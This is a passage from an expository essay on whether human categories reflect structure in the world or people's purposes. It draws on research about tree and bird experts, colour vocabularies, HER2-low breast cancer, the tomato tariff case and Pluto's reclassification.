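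Rubruck and colleagues explain why such a loss is hard to reverse. A network adjusts each connection in proportion to how much that would reduce its errors. When a feature barely affects the network's activity, these adjustments are tiny, so the feature remains unused even after it becomes relevant. The researchers also tested networks while keeping their internal representations fixed and letting only the final connections change. The type of earlier training then no longer affected how much a network gained from the gradual order, so the representations had evidently been responsible for that difference.

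The comparison does not establish that people's representations shrink in the same way, because the researchers had no recordings of people's brain activity. The networks also behaved differently from people. The gradual order helped them less with the exceptions, and it made them slightly worse on the bugs that followed the rule, whereas people improved on those too.

### Categories made for a goal

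In all these experiments, someone other than the learner had decided what the categories were. Lawrence Barsalou (1983), in *Ad Hoc Categories*, studied categories that people make up themselves to achieve a goal, such as things to sell at a garage sale or things to save from a burning house. A child, a cat, a passport and a photograph album have few features in common. Sorting the contents of a house by clusters of correlated features would never group them, but anyone who needs to save things from a fire can group them immediately.

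People agree that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is, and Barsalou found that they judge equally clearly which things are better examples of a category invented for a goal. In 1985 he showed that good examples of an ordinary category tend to be similar to its other members, while good examples of a goal-derived category tend to be close to an ideal. The best example of a food to avoid on a diet is one with a very large number of calories, even though most foods that dieters avoid have fewer.

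The attention weights in exemplar models cannot fully explain this, because they only adjust the importance of dimensions the person is already using. Someone fleeing a fire needs to consider how hard each of her belongings would be to replace, which she has probably never had to think about before. Her goal makes replaceability matter, but which things are hard to replace depends on facts about the world, so she works it out from what she knows about passports and photographs.

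Goal-derived categories are also more weakly linked to their members in memory. Barsalou found that, compared with ordinary categories such as fruit, people thought of the category less readily when given a member, and of the members less readily when given the category. This gives some support to Medin, Lynch and Solomon's suggestion that categories made to serve goals are a different kind of concept. But the links may be weak only because people rarely use these categories. Barsalou proposed that a category made on the spot can become established in memory if someone needs it often, as "things to pack in a suitcase" might for a person who travels every week.

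Brian Ross and Gregory Murphy (1999), in *Food for Thought*, found evidence that fits this proposal. People group foods by type, such as meat and vegetables, but also by when they eat them, such as breakfast foods and snacks. Eggs and cereal are very different types of food, but both are breakfast foods. Ross and Murphy used similarity ratings and a reaction-time test to measure how readily each category came to mind. Categories based on occasions came to mind less readily than those based on type, but more readily than categories invented for the experiment.

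Breakfast foods are probably more familiar as a category because people plan and eat breakfast every day. But they therefore also see eggs and cereal on the same tables and menus, so someone who had never planned a breakfast might learn the category just from seeing them together. Ross and Murphy did not control how often people had used each category or seen its members together. An experimenter could separate the effects by giving two groups the same mixture of unrelated objects every day, asking only one group to choose from them for a particular goal, and later testing how readily each group thinks of the chosen objects together.

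## Comparisons of experts and of languages

Researchers cannot give people twenty years of practice with real things and a reason to care about them. To study how a working life affects someone's categories, they have to find people who already differ. In 1997, Douglas Medin, Elizabeth Lynch, John Coley and Scott Atran compared people around Chicago who all knew trees well but worked with them for different reasons.

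### The same trees, sorted for different jobs

The experts included taxonomists, who mostly did research and teaching; landscapers, who chose trees to suit particular places; and park maintenance workers, who planted and pruned trees, treated diseases and removed dead wood. Each expert received cards with the names of 48 local trees and grouped the ones that "go together by nature". They then merged their groups into larger ones, split them into smaller ones, and explained their choices. The researchers measured how alike two trees were for an expert by how far up that expert's hierarchy they had to go to find a group containing both.

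*Tall is typical* (Lynch, Coley and Medin, 2000) reports that the taxonomists' sorting correlated with scientific classification at 0.97 and that none of their groups were based on use. The maintenance workers also sorted mainly by the trees' form, but they emphasized different features. Their main group based on use was "weed trees", which have weak wood, drop fruit and large leaves that clog gutters, or come up where nobody wants them. The landscapers made the most groups based on use, including street trees, shade trees and ornamental trees.

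This result partly supports both views. Even people who work with trees for a living most often grouped them by botany or form. But the instruction to group trees "by nature" may have encouraged that, so it is notable that the landscapers considered shade and streets at all.

Medin and his co-workers also asked which trees were likely to share an unfamiliar biological property. The taxonomists and maintenance workers answered in line with how they had sorted the trees. The landscapers had sorted them by use but reasoned from botanical relationships. Solomon, Medin and Lynch (1999), in *Concepts Do More Than Categorize*, suggest that the landscapers did not expect groups based on use to support conclusions about biology. They might have relied on those groups if asked whether a red oak would shade a house as well as a sugar maple does.

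The landscapers therefore had at least two ways of grouping trees and used whichever suited the question. A researcher who saw only their sorting would have concluded that their jobs had replaced botanical categories with practical ones.

### Reasoning about disease

In another task, the maintenance workers' reasoning did not match their sorting. Coley, Medin and colleagues (1996), in *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought*, told experts about two new diseases, each affecting two kinds of tree. In one problem, the first disease affected eastern white pine and weeping willow, and the second affected white birch and river birch. The experts had to say which disease would probably affect more other kinds of tree.

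Someone who reasons from similarity should choose the disease that attacks a pine and a willow over the one that attacks two birches. A pine and a willow have little in common, so a disease that attacks both can probably attack many trees, while the other may be limited to birches. Psychologists call this the diversity principle. Coley and colleagues decided which pair was more diverse from how the experts themselves had sorted the trees. They had also given similar problems about mammals to students in Michigan and to Itzaj Maya, who farm and hunt in the rainforest of Guatemala.

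| Group | Problems about | Chose the more diverse pair |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan students | Mammals | 96% |
| Taxonomists | Trees | 86% |
| Landscapers | Trees | 71% |
| Itzaj Maya | Mammals | 35% |
| Maintenance workers | Trees | 27% |

The maintenance workers said they chose the birches because birches catch diseases easily and people plant them everywhere, so the disease would have more chances to spread. The Itzaj gave similar reasons. One woman thought a disease of rats and mice would spread further than one shared by tapirs and squirrels, since rats and mice live close together, while the tapirs and squirrels had probably needed a biting bat to infect them. The Itzaj understood the value of a varied sample in other settings. When they imagined checking several bags of corn before buying them, they preferred to see cobs from two different bags.

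Coley and colleagues point out that the problems have no obviously correct answer. To a student who knows little about tapirs, "disease" is just a property that some animals share. A maintenance worker who treats sick trees has reason to think about how infections travel. However, the taxonomists and landscapers generally had more formal education than the maintenance workers, which may also have made them more inclined to treat the problem as an abstract exercise.

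Patrick Shafto and Coley varied the question in a 2003 study of commercial fishermen and students, which they and their colleagues describe in *Knowledge and Category-Based Induction*. They showed people pairs of sea creatures that shared either a disease or an unspecified property, and asked which other creatures would have it too. The students relied on biological similarity for both. The fishermen did the same for the unspecified property, but they were especially likely to extend a disease to creatures that eat the infected ones. They did not extend it in the same way to the infected creatures' prey, which suggests that they were thinking about how a disease passes up the food chain, and not just about which animals are associated with each other.

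This is better evidence than the comparison between tree experts, because the fishermen gave different answers when only the question differed. It supports a modest version of the relevance-first view. The fishermen still had the biological categories that the students used, and they returned to them when the question gave them no reason to use another relation.

Experts may also fall back on similarity when they have no time to think. The same chapter reports experiments in which musicians and people without musical training judged how well a fact about some composers supported a conclusion about others. When the musicians had time to think, they did not reliably prefer the arguments that their own grouping of composers by style would favour. They did prefer them under time pressure, and people without musical training preferred such arguments in both conditions.

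### What makes a good example of a tree

People agree much more on what is a tree than on which trees are the best examples. On the structure-first view, the best example should be an average tree that resembles many others, as a robin resembles many other birds. Lynch and colleagues asked 20 students and 24 of the tree experts to rate how good an example of a tree each of the 48 species was. The experts were five taxonomists, nine landscapers and ten maintenance workers.

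The experts rated the white oak as the best example of a tree, followed by the sugar maple and the bur oak. They generally gave higher ratings to trees that were tall and not weedy. With the other measures held constant, the absolute correlation with their ratings was 0.59 for weediness, 0.54 for height and only 0.35 for similarity to other trees. Leaving similarity out of the statistical model barely reduced its accuracy. A good example was therefore closer to an ideal than to an average, as Barsalou had found for categories that people make up to serve a goal.

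The students' ratings depended almost entirely on how familiar they were with each tree. They ranked the Amur maple first, while the experts ranked it 46th. Few of the students had heard of it, but they probably ranked it highly because they assumed it was like other maples.

Weediness fits the relevance-first view well, since a weed tree is one that makes trouble for people, and which trees count as weeds depends on the people. The experts whom Lynch and colleagues tested considered the sugar maple nearly the best tree there is. Lynch and colleagues mention that local ecologists, whom they did not test, consider it a destructive weed because its shade kills oak seedlings.

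But the effect of height is harder to explain by the experts' purposes. Tall trees give more shade, but the experts rarely mentioned shade. Lynch and colleagues think height may matter because it distinguishes trees from shrubs and other plants. However, height affected ratings across the whole range of heights, not only among trees small enough to pass for shrubs.

Weediness lowered the taxonomists' ratings about as much as the maintenance workers', although the taxonomists had made no group of weed trees when sorting. Height predicted the ratings of the taxonomists and landscapers but not reliably those of the maintenance workers. It would be hard to guess an expert's job from these ratings by considering only what each job requires. With only five taxonomists, some of this pattern may be due to chance.

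### Birds, dogs and fish

Expertise can also change how finely people categorise. In *Object Categories and Expertise*, Tanaka and Taylor tested people who had at least ten years' experience with either birds or dogs. Because nobody was an expert in both, each group could serve as a comparison for the other. Participants had two minutes to list the features of each of several categories, such as "animal", "bird" and "robin". At each level, Tanaka and Taylor counted the features a person had not already listed at a more general one.

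Outside their own field, experts added far more features at the basic level than below it, as Rosch's students had. In their own field, they added nearly as many for "robin" or "beagle" as for "bird" or "dog". About three quarters of the features they listed at the narrower level belonged to only one species or breed, so these features helped to tell robins from crows.

The experts could also use the narrower categories more quickly. In another experiment, they read a name, saw a picture and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. The table gives the average times for correct matches.

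| Group | Birds, narrow name | "Bird" | Dogs, narrow name | "Dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird experts | 635 ms | 616 ms | 731 ms | 638 ms |
| Dog experts | 824 ms | 737 ms | 608 ms | 630 ms |

The bird experts were about as quick to confirm that a picture showed a robin as that it showed a bird. With dogs, they took nearly a tenth of a second longer to confirm the breed than to confirm that the picture showed a dog. The dog experts showed the opposite pattern.

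On Tanaka and Taylor's account, experience makes a narrower level easier to use but does not change which level is basic. "Dog" is still the most general level at which the animals have much the same shape, however much a breeder knows about beagles.

What the experts did with the animals also seems to have mattered. When asked to name pictures as fast as possible, bird experts used the species name for 74% of the birds, while dog experts used the breed name for only 40% of the dogs. Birdwatchers spend their time identifying species. Dog experts train, groom and breed dogs, usually of one or two breeds, and only one of them had worked directly with the breeds in the pictures. Bird experts also listed more of each species' habits, such as where it lives and how it feeds, which help identify a bird in the field.

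In 1989, James Boster and Jeffrey Johnson compared sport fishermen with students who knew little about fish. The students' judgements of which fish were similar matched scientific classification more closely than the fishermen's did, and the students agreed with each other more. Boster and Johnson's explanation was that anyone can see the form of a fish, but it takes experience to learn how it behaves on a line or whether it is good to eat. The students therefore relied on form, which is a good guide to biological relationships.

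So experience with fish moved people away from scientific classification, while experience with trees had brought the taxonomists very close to it. The categories people form as they learn more depend partly on what they want the knowledge for, so more knowledge does not lead everyone towards a single set already present in the world.

### Purpose, experience and choice

But all these comparisons are limited because nobody assigned the experts to their fields. Someone may take up birdwatching because she already notices small differences in plumage, and someone who likes classifying things may become a taxonomist. Like Rosch's airplane mechanic, the experts also got different experience from their work, as well as different purposes. A maintenance worker sees more sick trees than a taxonomist does, and more of the species that cities plant.

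Researchers can measure some of these differences. Lynch and colleagues recorded how often the experts said they worked with each species and how common it was along the streets of two suburbs. Neither measure reliably predicted the experts' ratings after controlling for height, weediness and the other measures. This makes it less likely that the best examples were just the trees the experts saw most. It does not rule out other effects of experience, such as having cleared gutters under some trees but not others.

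Training people from scratch is a stronger test. In 2005, James Tanaka, Tim Curran and David Sheinberg taught some people to identify species of owls but only to recognise wading birds as wading birds. Others did the reverse. Afterwards, people had improved more at telling apart birds from the family whose species they had learned, including species they had never seen. Everyone had seen the two families equally often, so the extra improvement could not have come from more exposure, and nobody had chosen which family to specialise in.

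This fits the weak form of the relevance-first view, and it makes a similar explanation more plausible for the birdwatchers in the 1991 study. But it does not apply to everything that distinguishes experts, since a short course cannot give someone a landscaper's knowledge of where trees will thrive.

### Species that people name everywhere

Comparisons across cultures provide some of the best evidence for the structure-first view. Anthropologists have found that all societies seem to classify plants and animals in similar ways, as Atran, Medin and Ross note in *Evolution and Devolution of Knowledge*. If purposes decided which distinctions people make, these classifications should differ between societies that live in different ways.

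In the mountains of New Guinea, the biologist Ernst Mayr counted 137 species of bird. The local people had 136 names for them, combining only two species that are hard to tell apart. Boster later asked American students to sort preserved South American birds they had never seen. The students' groupings resembled those of the Jivaroan peoples who live among the birds. The students could not have had the same uses for the birds, so they were probably responding to the same visible differences.

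Botanists and local people show similar agreement about plants. In *Can Community Members Identify Tropical Tree Species for REDD+ Carbon and Biodiversity*, botanists and local monitors recorded the same 1,071 trees in a forest in Yunnan, China. The botanists distinguished 161 kinds, and 111 of their species matched the monitors' names one to one. *Folkbotanical classification* covers a rural region of Switzerland, where people recognised 316 general kinds of plant. Of these, 186 matched a scientific genus, 110 something narrower, such as a species, and 20 something broader. Swiss villagers have been to school and may own field guides, so their agreement with botanists is weaker evidence than agreement between people who have had no contact.

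Brent Berlin, an anthropologist who worked with Tzeltal Maya in Mexico, attributed such results to gaps between living things that anyone can perceive. He argued that the living things in any one place fall into a limited number of obviously different groups, which are practically "crying out to be named". The most important level in his account is the *folk generic*, which includes oak and trout. He pointed out that people also name many plants they have no practical use for.

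Eugene Hunn, who had also studied the Tzeltal, objected in 1982 that Berlin had neglected the practical importance of plants and animals. Learning and remembering names takes effort, and people make that effort where it helps them. The Tzeltal lump most butterflies together but distinguish many kinds of caterpillar, because some are good to eat and others destroy crops. Butterflies are at least as easy to tell apart, so visible differences alone do not explain this. Hunn also thought that some broad categories, such as the plants English speakers call weeds, largely consist of what is left after people name what they care about.

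The many names for useless plants are evidence against the strong form of the relevance-first view, though not decisive evidence. A person who gathers an edible plant needs to recognise the inedible ones that grow beside it, and an observer may overlook minor or rare uses. But a fair test needs uses that an observer can identify without looking at the names, as Hunn could with the caterpillars.

Berlin and Hunn may each be right about a different part of the same system. People seem to agree most about the narrow groups that look most distinct. In Switzerland, the groups between these and broad categories such as "tree" often depended on something other than the plants' form. Perception may provide most of the narrow groups, while use influences which ones people subdivide and how they combine them.

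Experiments on inference also suggest shared structure, but its source is less clear. When American students extend an unfamiliar property, they favour categories at the level of trout and oak, although their basic level is fish and tree. Coley and colleagues found that the Itzaj Maya favour the same level, even though they know far more about plants and animals than the students do.

The students may have learned from language which level of category to trust. The name "red oak" implies that a red oak is a kind of oak, while "oak" does not contain the word "tree". A child could therefore work out that oaks form an important group without looking at one. Atran, Estin and colleagues propose instead that people everywhere expect each such kind to have an underlying essence that causes its properties, and that this expectation may be a product of evolution. Neither explanation requires the students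 to have discovered a cluster of features in nature.

### Colour words and what people need to say

In 1969, Berlin and Paul Kay argued that languages share a small stock of basic colour categories, even though the spectrum is continuous. It has no gaps like the one between oaks and pines, so each language might have divided it however its speakers found useful. In the later World Color Survey, speakers of 110 unwritten languages named 330 coloured chips. The languages differed in how many colour words they had, but their categories tended to centre on similar colours.

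In 2007, Terry Regier, Kay and Naveen Khetarpal proposed an explanation based on human colour vision, which makes some pairs of colours look more different than others. A good set of words groups colours that look alike and separates those that do not. The researchers shifted all of each language's category boundaries around the circle of hues. For about three quarters of the languages, every shifted version grouped colours less well than the real one. These differences in how similar colours look are a kind of structure, but they come from human eyes and brains rather than from the light.

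Vision alone cannot explain why languages differ, because people in different societies see colours in much the same way. Efficiency models therefore add *communicative need*, which is how often speakers have to refer to each colour. A speaker has a colour *c* in mind and says a word, and the listener guesses a colour *ĉ* from the word. If *p*(*c*) is the need for *c*, the average error is

Σ *p*(*c*) · (distance between *c* and *ĉ*)²

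Suppose berries come in four evenly spaced shades (crimson, scarlet, orange and yellow) and a language has only two words for them. On hearing a word, the listener guesses the average of the shades it covers, weighted by how often people need to talk about each one, so the best place to divide the shades depends on what people talk about.

| Where the words divide | Error if all four shades come up equally | Error if crimson and scarlet come up 45% of the time each, and orange and yellow 5% each |
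|---|---|---|
| Between crimson and scarlet | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Between scarlet and orange | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Between orange and yellow | 0.50 | 0.33 |

People see the shades the same way in both cases. But when they talk mostly about the red ones, the best vocabulary separates crimson from scarlet and uses a single word for everything else.

In 2018, Noga Zaslavsky, Charles Kemp, Regier and Tishby used the information bottleneck to analyse English and the languages of the World Color Survey. In their analysis, a word takes the place of the stored category T. More detailed vocabularies take more bits but let the listener recover the colour more accurately. Every language came close to the greatest accuracy theoretically possible for a vocabulary of its complexity, and the languages differed mainly in how much complexity their speakers accepted in return for accuracy. But Zaslavsky and her co-workers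 estimated need from the naming data and assumed that it was the same for every language. Their result therefore shows that the vocabularies are efficient but gives only indirect evidence about what people need to say.

Edward Gibson and his colleagues looked for more direct evidence in 2017. Their study included the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon. In every language they examined, words conveyed warm colours such as red and yellow more precisely than cool ones such as blue and green. In a large set of photographs, the objects people had picked out tended to have warm colours and the backgrounds cool ones. The researchers concluded that languages have more precise words for warm colours because people talk more about objects than about backgrounds.

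In 2019, Zaslavsky, Kemp, Tishby and Regier rejected Gibson's argument but not his conclusion. They showed that the structure of colour perception could produce the same difference between warm and cool colours without any difference in need. However, they still found signs of need in the naming data beyond what perception predicted.

In 2021, Colin Twomey, Gareth Roberts, David Brainard and Joshua Plotkin estimated how much speakers need to refer to each colour, separately for each of 130 languages. They inferred this from the colours that speakers chose as the best example of each word. The need to refer to some colours was about 30 times as great as for others. The most needed colours tended to be those of salient objects, including ripe fruits that primates eat. Geography and local plants and animals partly accounted for differences in need between languages. Allowing for these differences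 improved predictions of which colours each word covers.

This is the closest that research on colour has come to testing whether different purposes produce different categories, but the needs are still inferred from vocabulary. A language could have its best example of red in an unusual place for historical reasons, such as borrowing a word from its neighbours, and researchers using this method would infer an unusual need. The match with fruit helps because it uses information from outside the vocabulary. The research mostly lacks a count, independent of colour words, of how often people in each society talk about each colour.

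Emil Carlsson, Devdatt Dubhashi and Regier found in 2023 that many artificial vocabularies are highly efficient by the bottleneck measure but unlike those of any human language. Simulated learners arrived at humanlike vocabularies more reliably when they both learned words from a previous generation and used them to communicate. So we can't tell from a vocabulary's efficiency whether it came from people's needs, from what is easy to learn, or from both.

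An older objection is that researchers who use coloured chips decide in advance which dimension is relevant, and this may make languages look more alike than they are. In 1955, Harold Conklin described how the Hanunóo of the Philippines used a word that seemed to mean light green. They also applied it to a shiny, wet, brown piece of freshly cut bamboo, because the word referred to freshness and moisture as well as colour. Nobody could discover this by showing people dry chips that differ only in colour.

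People divide colours into some categories before they need to communicate about them. In 2017, Anna Skelton and her colleagues reported that infants of four to six months, who have no colour words, grouped hues into categories with boundaries like those common in the world's languages. A language may therefore start from divisions that its speakers' vision already favours, then keep some and merge others.

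People can still tell two colours apart when their language has one word for both. Russian has separate basic words for dark and light blue, and in a 2007 experiment by Jonathan Winawer and colleagues, Russian speakers distinguished two blues faster if the words for them differed. English speakers could do the task but had no such advantage. The Russian speakers lost their advantage when they had to repeat numbers silently at the same time, which suggests that the words had been helping them during the task and had not permanently changed what they saw.

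Comparing the same community at two different times is better than comparing two communities that differ in many ways. Nafaanra, a language of Ghana, had three main colour words when researchers recorded it for the World Color Survey in 1978. Zaslavsky and colleagues compared those records with new ones from 2018 and found that speakers had added several more, and that the vocabulary had remained efficient as it grew. But over those forty years the speakers also had a great deal of contact with languages that had more colour words, so they may have needed finer distinctions or simply picked them up from their neighbours.

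## Cases in which a new purpose created a new category

Nobody knows exactly why speakers of Nafaanra adopted each new colour word. Regulators, courts and scientific bodies usually record when they changed a category and the reason they gave, so it is easier to check whether a new purpose came before the change.

Categories can change in different ways. A forager who used to pick any smooth berry may start to separate the red ones from the yellow ones. She has made a new distinction, because she now responds to a difference she used to ignore. If skins ranged gradually from smooth to rough, she might find that slightly rough berries were safe and start picking those too, which would move a boundary between berries she could already tell apart. Or she might start calling the smooth ones "sweets" but treat them exactly as before, which would change only the name.

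### Which breast tumours a drug can treat

HER2 is a protein on the surface of cells, and some breast tumours produce far too much of it. To measure HER2, a laboratory stains a slice of the tumour with an antibody that sticks to the protein. A pathologist then scores the sample 0, 1+, 2+ or 3+, based on how strongly and completely the stain outlines the cells. A score of 2+ is ambiguous, so the laboratory also checks for extra copies of the HER2 gene.

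For years, doctors needed only to separate HER2-positive tumours, which scored 3+ or had extra gene copies, from HER2-negative tumours, which were all the rest. Turashvili, Gao and colleagues explain in *Low interobserver agreement among subspecialised breast pathologists in evaluating HER2-low breast cancer* that only patients with positive tumours could traditionally receive drugs directed at HER2. Mistaking a 0 for a 1+ therefore made no difference to anyone's treatment. Denkert, Sperling and colleagues (2025) note in *Report of a national external quality assessment program for HER2-low expression* that even published tests of laboratories' accuracy had counted 0 and 1+ as a single result for this reason.

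Trastuzumab deruxtecan changed that. It is an older HER2 antibody, trastuzumab, with about eight molecules of a cell poison attached. The antibody binds to HER2, the cell takes it in, and enzymes release the poison. The poison can also kill neighbouring cells, whatever their HER2 level. According to *HER2-Low Breast Cancer* (2023), in tumours with little HER2, the protein seems to matter mainly as a docking site for the drug.

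The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved trastuzumab deruxtecan for HER2-low breast cancer on 5 August 2022. "HER2-low" meant a HER2 protein staining score of 1+, or 2+ without extra copies of the HER2 gene. The FDA (2022) relied on the DESTINY-Breast04 trial, which randomly assigned 373 patients to the new drug and 184 to standard chemotherapy. All of them had HER2-low tumours that had spread or that surgeons could not remove. The median time before the cancer progressed or the patient died was 9.9 months with the new drug and 5.1 months with chemotherapy. Median survival was 23.4 months with the new drug and 16.8 months with chemotherapy.

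The trial had excluded tumours with a score of 0, so doctors could not learn from it whether the drug helped patients with those tumours. A score of 0 covers both tumours with no staining and tumours with faint, partial staining in up to 10% of their cells. In another trial, DAISY, about 30% of patients with a score of 0 benefited from the drug. Turashvili and colleagues describe this result as almost identical to the one for patients with a score of 1+.

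DESTINY-Breast06 then included 153 patients with this faint staining, along with 713 whose tumours were HER2-low. On 27 January 2025, the regulator extended its approval to the faintly stained tumours under the name "HER2-ultralow". The extension covered only cancers that respond to hormones and had progressed despite hormone treatment.

| What the pathologist sees | Score | Older category | Category for the new drug |
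|---|---|---|---|
| No staining | 0 | Negative | None |
| Faint, partial staining in up to 10% of cells | 0 | Negative | Ultralow |
| Faint, partial staining in more than 10% of cells | 1+ | Negative | Low |
| Weak to moderate staining all round the cells, no extra gene copies | 2+ | Negative | Low |
| The same staining, with extra gene copies | 2+ | Positive | Positive |
| Strong staining all round the cells | 3+ | Positive | Positive |

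The evidence is weaker for the ultralow group than for the low group. The FDA (2025) reports a median of 15.1 months without progression on the new drug and 8.3 on chemotherapy, but the analysis was exploratory. The hazard ratio, which compares how fast patients on the two treatments got worse or died, was 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 1.17. That interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so these patients' results alone do not establish a benefit.

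HER2-low came mainly from moving an existing boundary. Pathologists already scored 0 and 1+ separately, and the approval lowered the limit for treatment to the line between them. HER2-ultralow is closer to a new distinction. Pathologists could always have seen faint staining in a few cells, but the scale had no separate score for it, so they reported these tumours together with those that had no staining.

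Some disagreement was also only about the name and did not affect which treatment patients could get. Turashvili and colleagues describe 2023 guidelines that kept the label "HER2-negative" and recommended adding a comment that patients with a score of 1+, or 2+ without extra gene copies, might be eligible for the drug. A reporting protocol from March 2023 allowed pathologists to write "HER2 Low" instead.

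The old category still serves another purpose. On 17 January 2025, ten days before it recognised HER2-ultralow, the FDA (2025) approved datopotamab deruxtecan, which binds to a different protein, for certain HER2-negative tumours. Here "HER2-negative" still covers 0, 1+ and 2+ without extra gene copies. A doctor who prescribes both drugs needs categories fine enough for both groupings, and can combine them when only the broad one matters.

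### Whether pathologists could agree

If people neglect differences that don't matter, pathologists should have agreed less about 0 and 1+ before 2022, and more once treatment depended on it. Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which allows for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two pathologists who each scored a random half of the slides as 0 would agree on about half of them. If they instead agreed on 80%, κ would be (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

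Before the approval, *Clinical, pathological, and PAM50 gene expression features of HER2-low breast cancer* reported that five specialists who scored 100 tumours from across the whole scale all agreed on 65. For 15 of the 35 disputed tumours, the choice was between 0 and 1+. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.92 for a score of 3+, 0.82 for 0 and 0.67 for 1+. Turashvili and colleagues cite a larger study in which 18 pathologists scored 170 biopsies without knowing that low scores had become important. Their agreement was 26% for scores of 0 and 1+ and 58% for 2+ and 3+.

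These results fit the relevance-first view, but faint staining is also harder to judge than strong staining. A pathologist deciding between 0 and 1+ often has to estimate whether slightly more or less than a tenth of the cells have a faint outline. Studies of training are more informative because they compare the same people at two times.

In *Global Study on the Accuracy of Human Epidermal Growth Factor Receptor 2-Low* (2024), Rüschoff, Penner and colleagues gave a four-hour course to 77 pathologists from 14 countries. Before the course, with the staining method that the regulator had approved for selecting patients, the pathologists recognised 74.6% of the tumours that experts scored as 0. Afterwards, they recognised 89.2%. Two of the authors worked for Daiichi Sankyo, which makes the drug.

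Turashvili and colleagues had less success with six breast specialists, all of whom already knew why the difference mattered. The specialists estimated the percentage of stained cells in 106 tumours before and after learning a step-by-step method. For the 10% boundary, κ went from 0.57 to 0.55, although they spent an average of 20 seconds longer per slide after training. This was a harder test, because every tumour had originally scored 0 or 1+. It also measured whether the specialists agreed with each other, whereas Rüschoff and colleagues measured whether pathologists agreed with an expert standard that the course had presumably taught them.

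The quick gains in the larger study suggest that some earlier disagreement came from a habit of ignoring the difference, much like learned inattention in the laboratory. But looking more carefully can't correct for a badly stained slide. Denkert and colleagues offered 66 German institutions an online seminar, then sent them ten tumours to classify as HER2-0, HER2-low or HER2-positive. The institutions classified 86% of the samples correctly, even though the organisers had chosen only tumours on which seven reference institutes agreed. Reviewers found technical faults in the staining at 20 of 21 laboratories that failed that part of the test. Their stains were typically too intense, which made tumours seem to have more HER2 than they did.

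Agreement on the ultralow category is worse. In *HER2‐Ultralow*, three pathologists re-examined 300 slides that had previously scored 0. They put 104, 121 and 148 slides in the ultralow group, but all three agreed on only 43 (κ = 0.27). By contrast, Wróbel, Vandenberghe and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of human epidermal growth factor receptor 2 (HER2) immunohistochemistry scoring*, reported a κ of 0.68 among trained pathologists for separating no staining from any staining, and 0.79 for separating 0 from higher scores. They worked for AstraZeneca, which sells the drug with Daiichi Sankyo. Pathologists can evidently learn to make these distinctions more consistently, but the distinctions began to matter to patients well before everyone could make them reliably.

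### The tomato in tariff law

In 1883, the US Congress put a 10% duty on imported vegetables but let most fruit in free. Edward Hedden, the collector of the port of New York, charged the duty on tomatoes that John Nix and his partners brought from the West Indies in spring 1886. They sued for a refund, arguing that tomatoes are fruit. Justice Horace Gray wrote the Supreme Court's opinion, which *Cabinet* magazine later reprinted as *It’s a Vegetable, Goddamn It!* (2006).

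At the trial, the importers' lawyer read dictionary definitions of "fruit" as the part of a plant that contains the seed. Two men who had sold fruit and vegetables for 30 years testified that those words had no special meaning in the trade. The court decided to give the terms their ordinary meaning and ruled against the importers on 10 May 1893.

In *Nix v. Hedden*, the US Supreme Court accepted that tomatoes are botanically the fruit of a vine, as are cucumbers, squashes, beans and peas. But people grow all of these in kitchen gardens and usually eat them with the main course of dinner, not as dessert. The court cited an earlier case in which it had refused to class beans as seeds because people mainly use them as a vegetable.

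The ruling settled which of two existing categories, fruit or vegetable, determined the duty on tomatoes. Cooks already treated tomatoes as vegetables, and Hedden had already taxed them as vegetables. The ruling made no new distinction and left the culinary and botanical categories, and their names, unchanged. The court relied on ordinary usage, which already reflected how people use tomatoes at dinner, and did not ask which classification would best serve the aims of the tariff.

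The case is therefore good evidence that people can keep two classifications of the same things for different purposes, as the landscapers did with trees, but poor evidence that a new purpose creates a new category.

### How Pluto stopped being a planet

From 1992 on, astronomers found many bodies orbiting beyond Neptune, and Pluto's orbit and physical properties suggested that it was one of them. They then discovered 2003 UB313, now called Eris, which seemed to be larger than Pluto. *Planet*, from the French institute for celestial mechanics (IMCCE), describes the question this raised of why Eris should not be a planet if Pluto was one.

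The International Astronomical Union (IAU), which oversees the naming of planets and their moons, took up the definition of a planet in Prague in August 2006. The IAU's *Draft Resolution 5 for GA-XXVI* (2006) began by requiring a planet to have enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round. On 16 August, the IAU (2006) announced that this definition would give the solar system twelve planets, including Pluto and Ceres, the largest asteroid.

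Eight days later, members adopted a definition that also required a planet to have "cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit", which left eight planets. Pluto, Ceres and 2003 UB313 are round but share their regions with many other bodies, so the IAU classed them as "dwarf planets", a category separate from planets.

The change moved the boundary of "planet", using a difference that astronomers could appreciate only after they had found Pluto's neighbours. IAU members also voted separately on a new category and its name. They recognised Pluto as the prototype of a new group of bodies beyond Neptune by 237 votes to 157, but rejected the name "plutonian objects" by 186 to 183, so the group was officially recognised without a name (IAU, 2006).

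### Whether discoveries explain these changes

One objection is that new purposes may have had little to do with these new categories. Scientists sometimes redraw categories because they have learned more about how the world divides into kinds. That explanation is plausible when people's purpose has stayed the same and the things they newly group together share more than the feature that defines the group.

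The structure-first view works well for Pluto. The IAU said it wanted its names to reflect current understanding, and that understanding had changed. Pluto's orbit and physical properties resembled those of the newly discovered bodies, much as one would expect on the structure-first view. Practical consequences can't have forced the decision either. Ekers (2006), writing as the IAU's president, pointed out in *IAU Planet Definition Committee* that no national or international law enforces such decisions.

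Still, the same discoveries were compatible with twelve planets on 16 August and eight on 24 August, and Pluto had not changed in between. Researchers who study the surfaces and interiors of round worlds have reason to group Pluto with Mars, while those who study how large bodies come to dominate their orbits have reason to separate them. Astronomers had to decide which of at least two sensible distinctions the word "planet" should follow.

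The objection doesn't apply to the tomato case, because nobody had discovered anything new about tomatoes. Both sides could agree on the botany, and the court didn't base its decision on it.

HER2 is the most difficult case because there is some evidence of underlying structure. *Comparison of Management and Outcomes in ERBB2-Low vs ERBB2-Zero Metastatic Breast Cancer* (ERBB2 is another name for HER2) found slightly longer survival among French patients with HER2-low tumours than among those with a score of 0. Denkert and colleagues cite a similar difference among 41,610 Danish patients. But Dana-Farber's *Study finds breast cancers with low levels of HER2 protein are not a distinct subtype* attributes most differences between the two groups to hormone receptors, not HER2. Denkert and colleagues call HER2-low mainly a clinically relevant category and describe the 10% cut-off as arbitrary.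 Biologists looking for the largest gap between tumours would probably not have drawn a line there.

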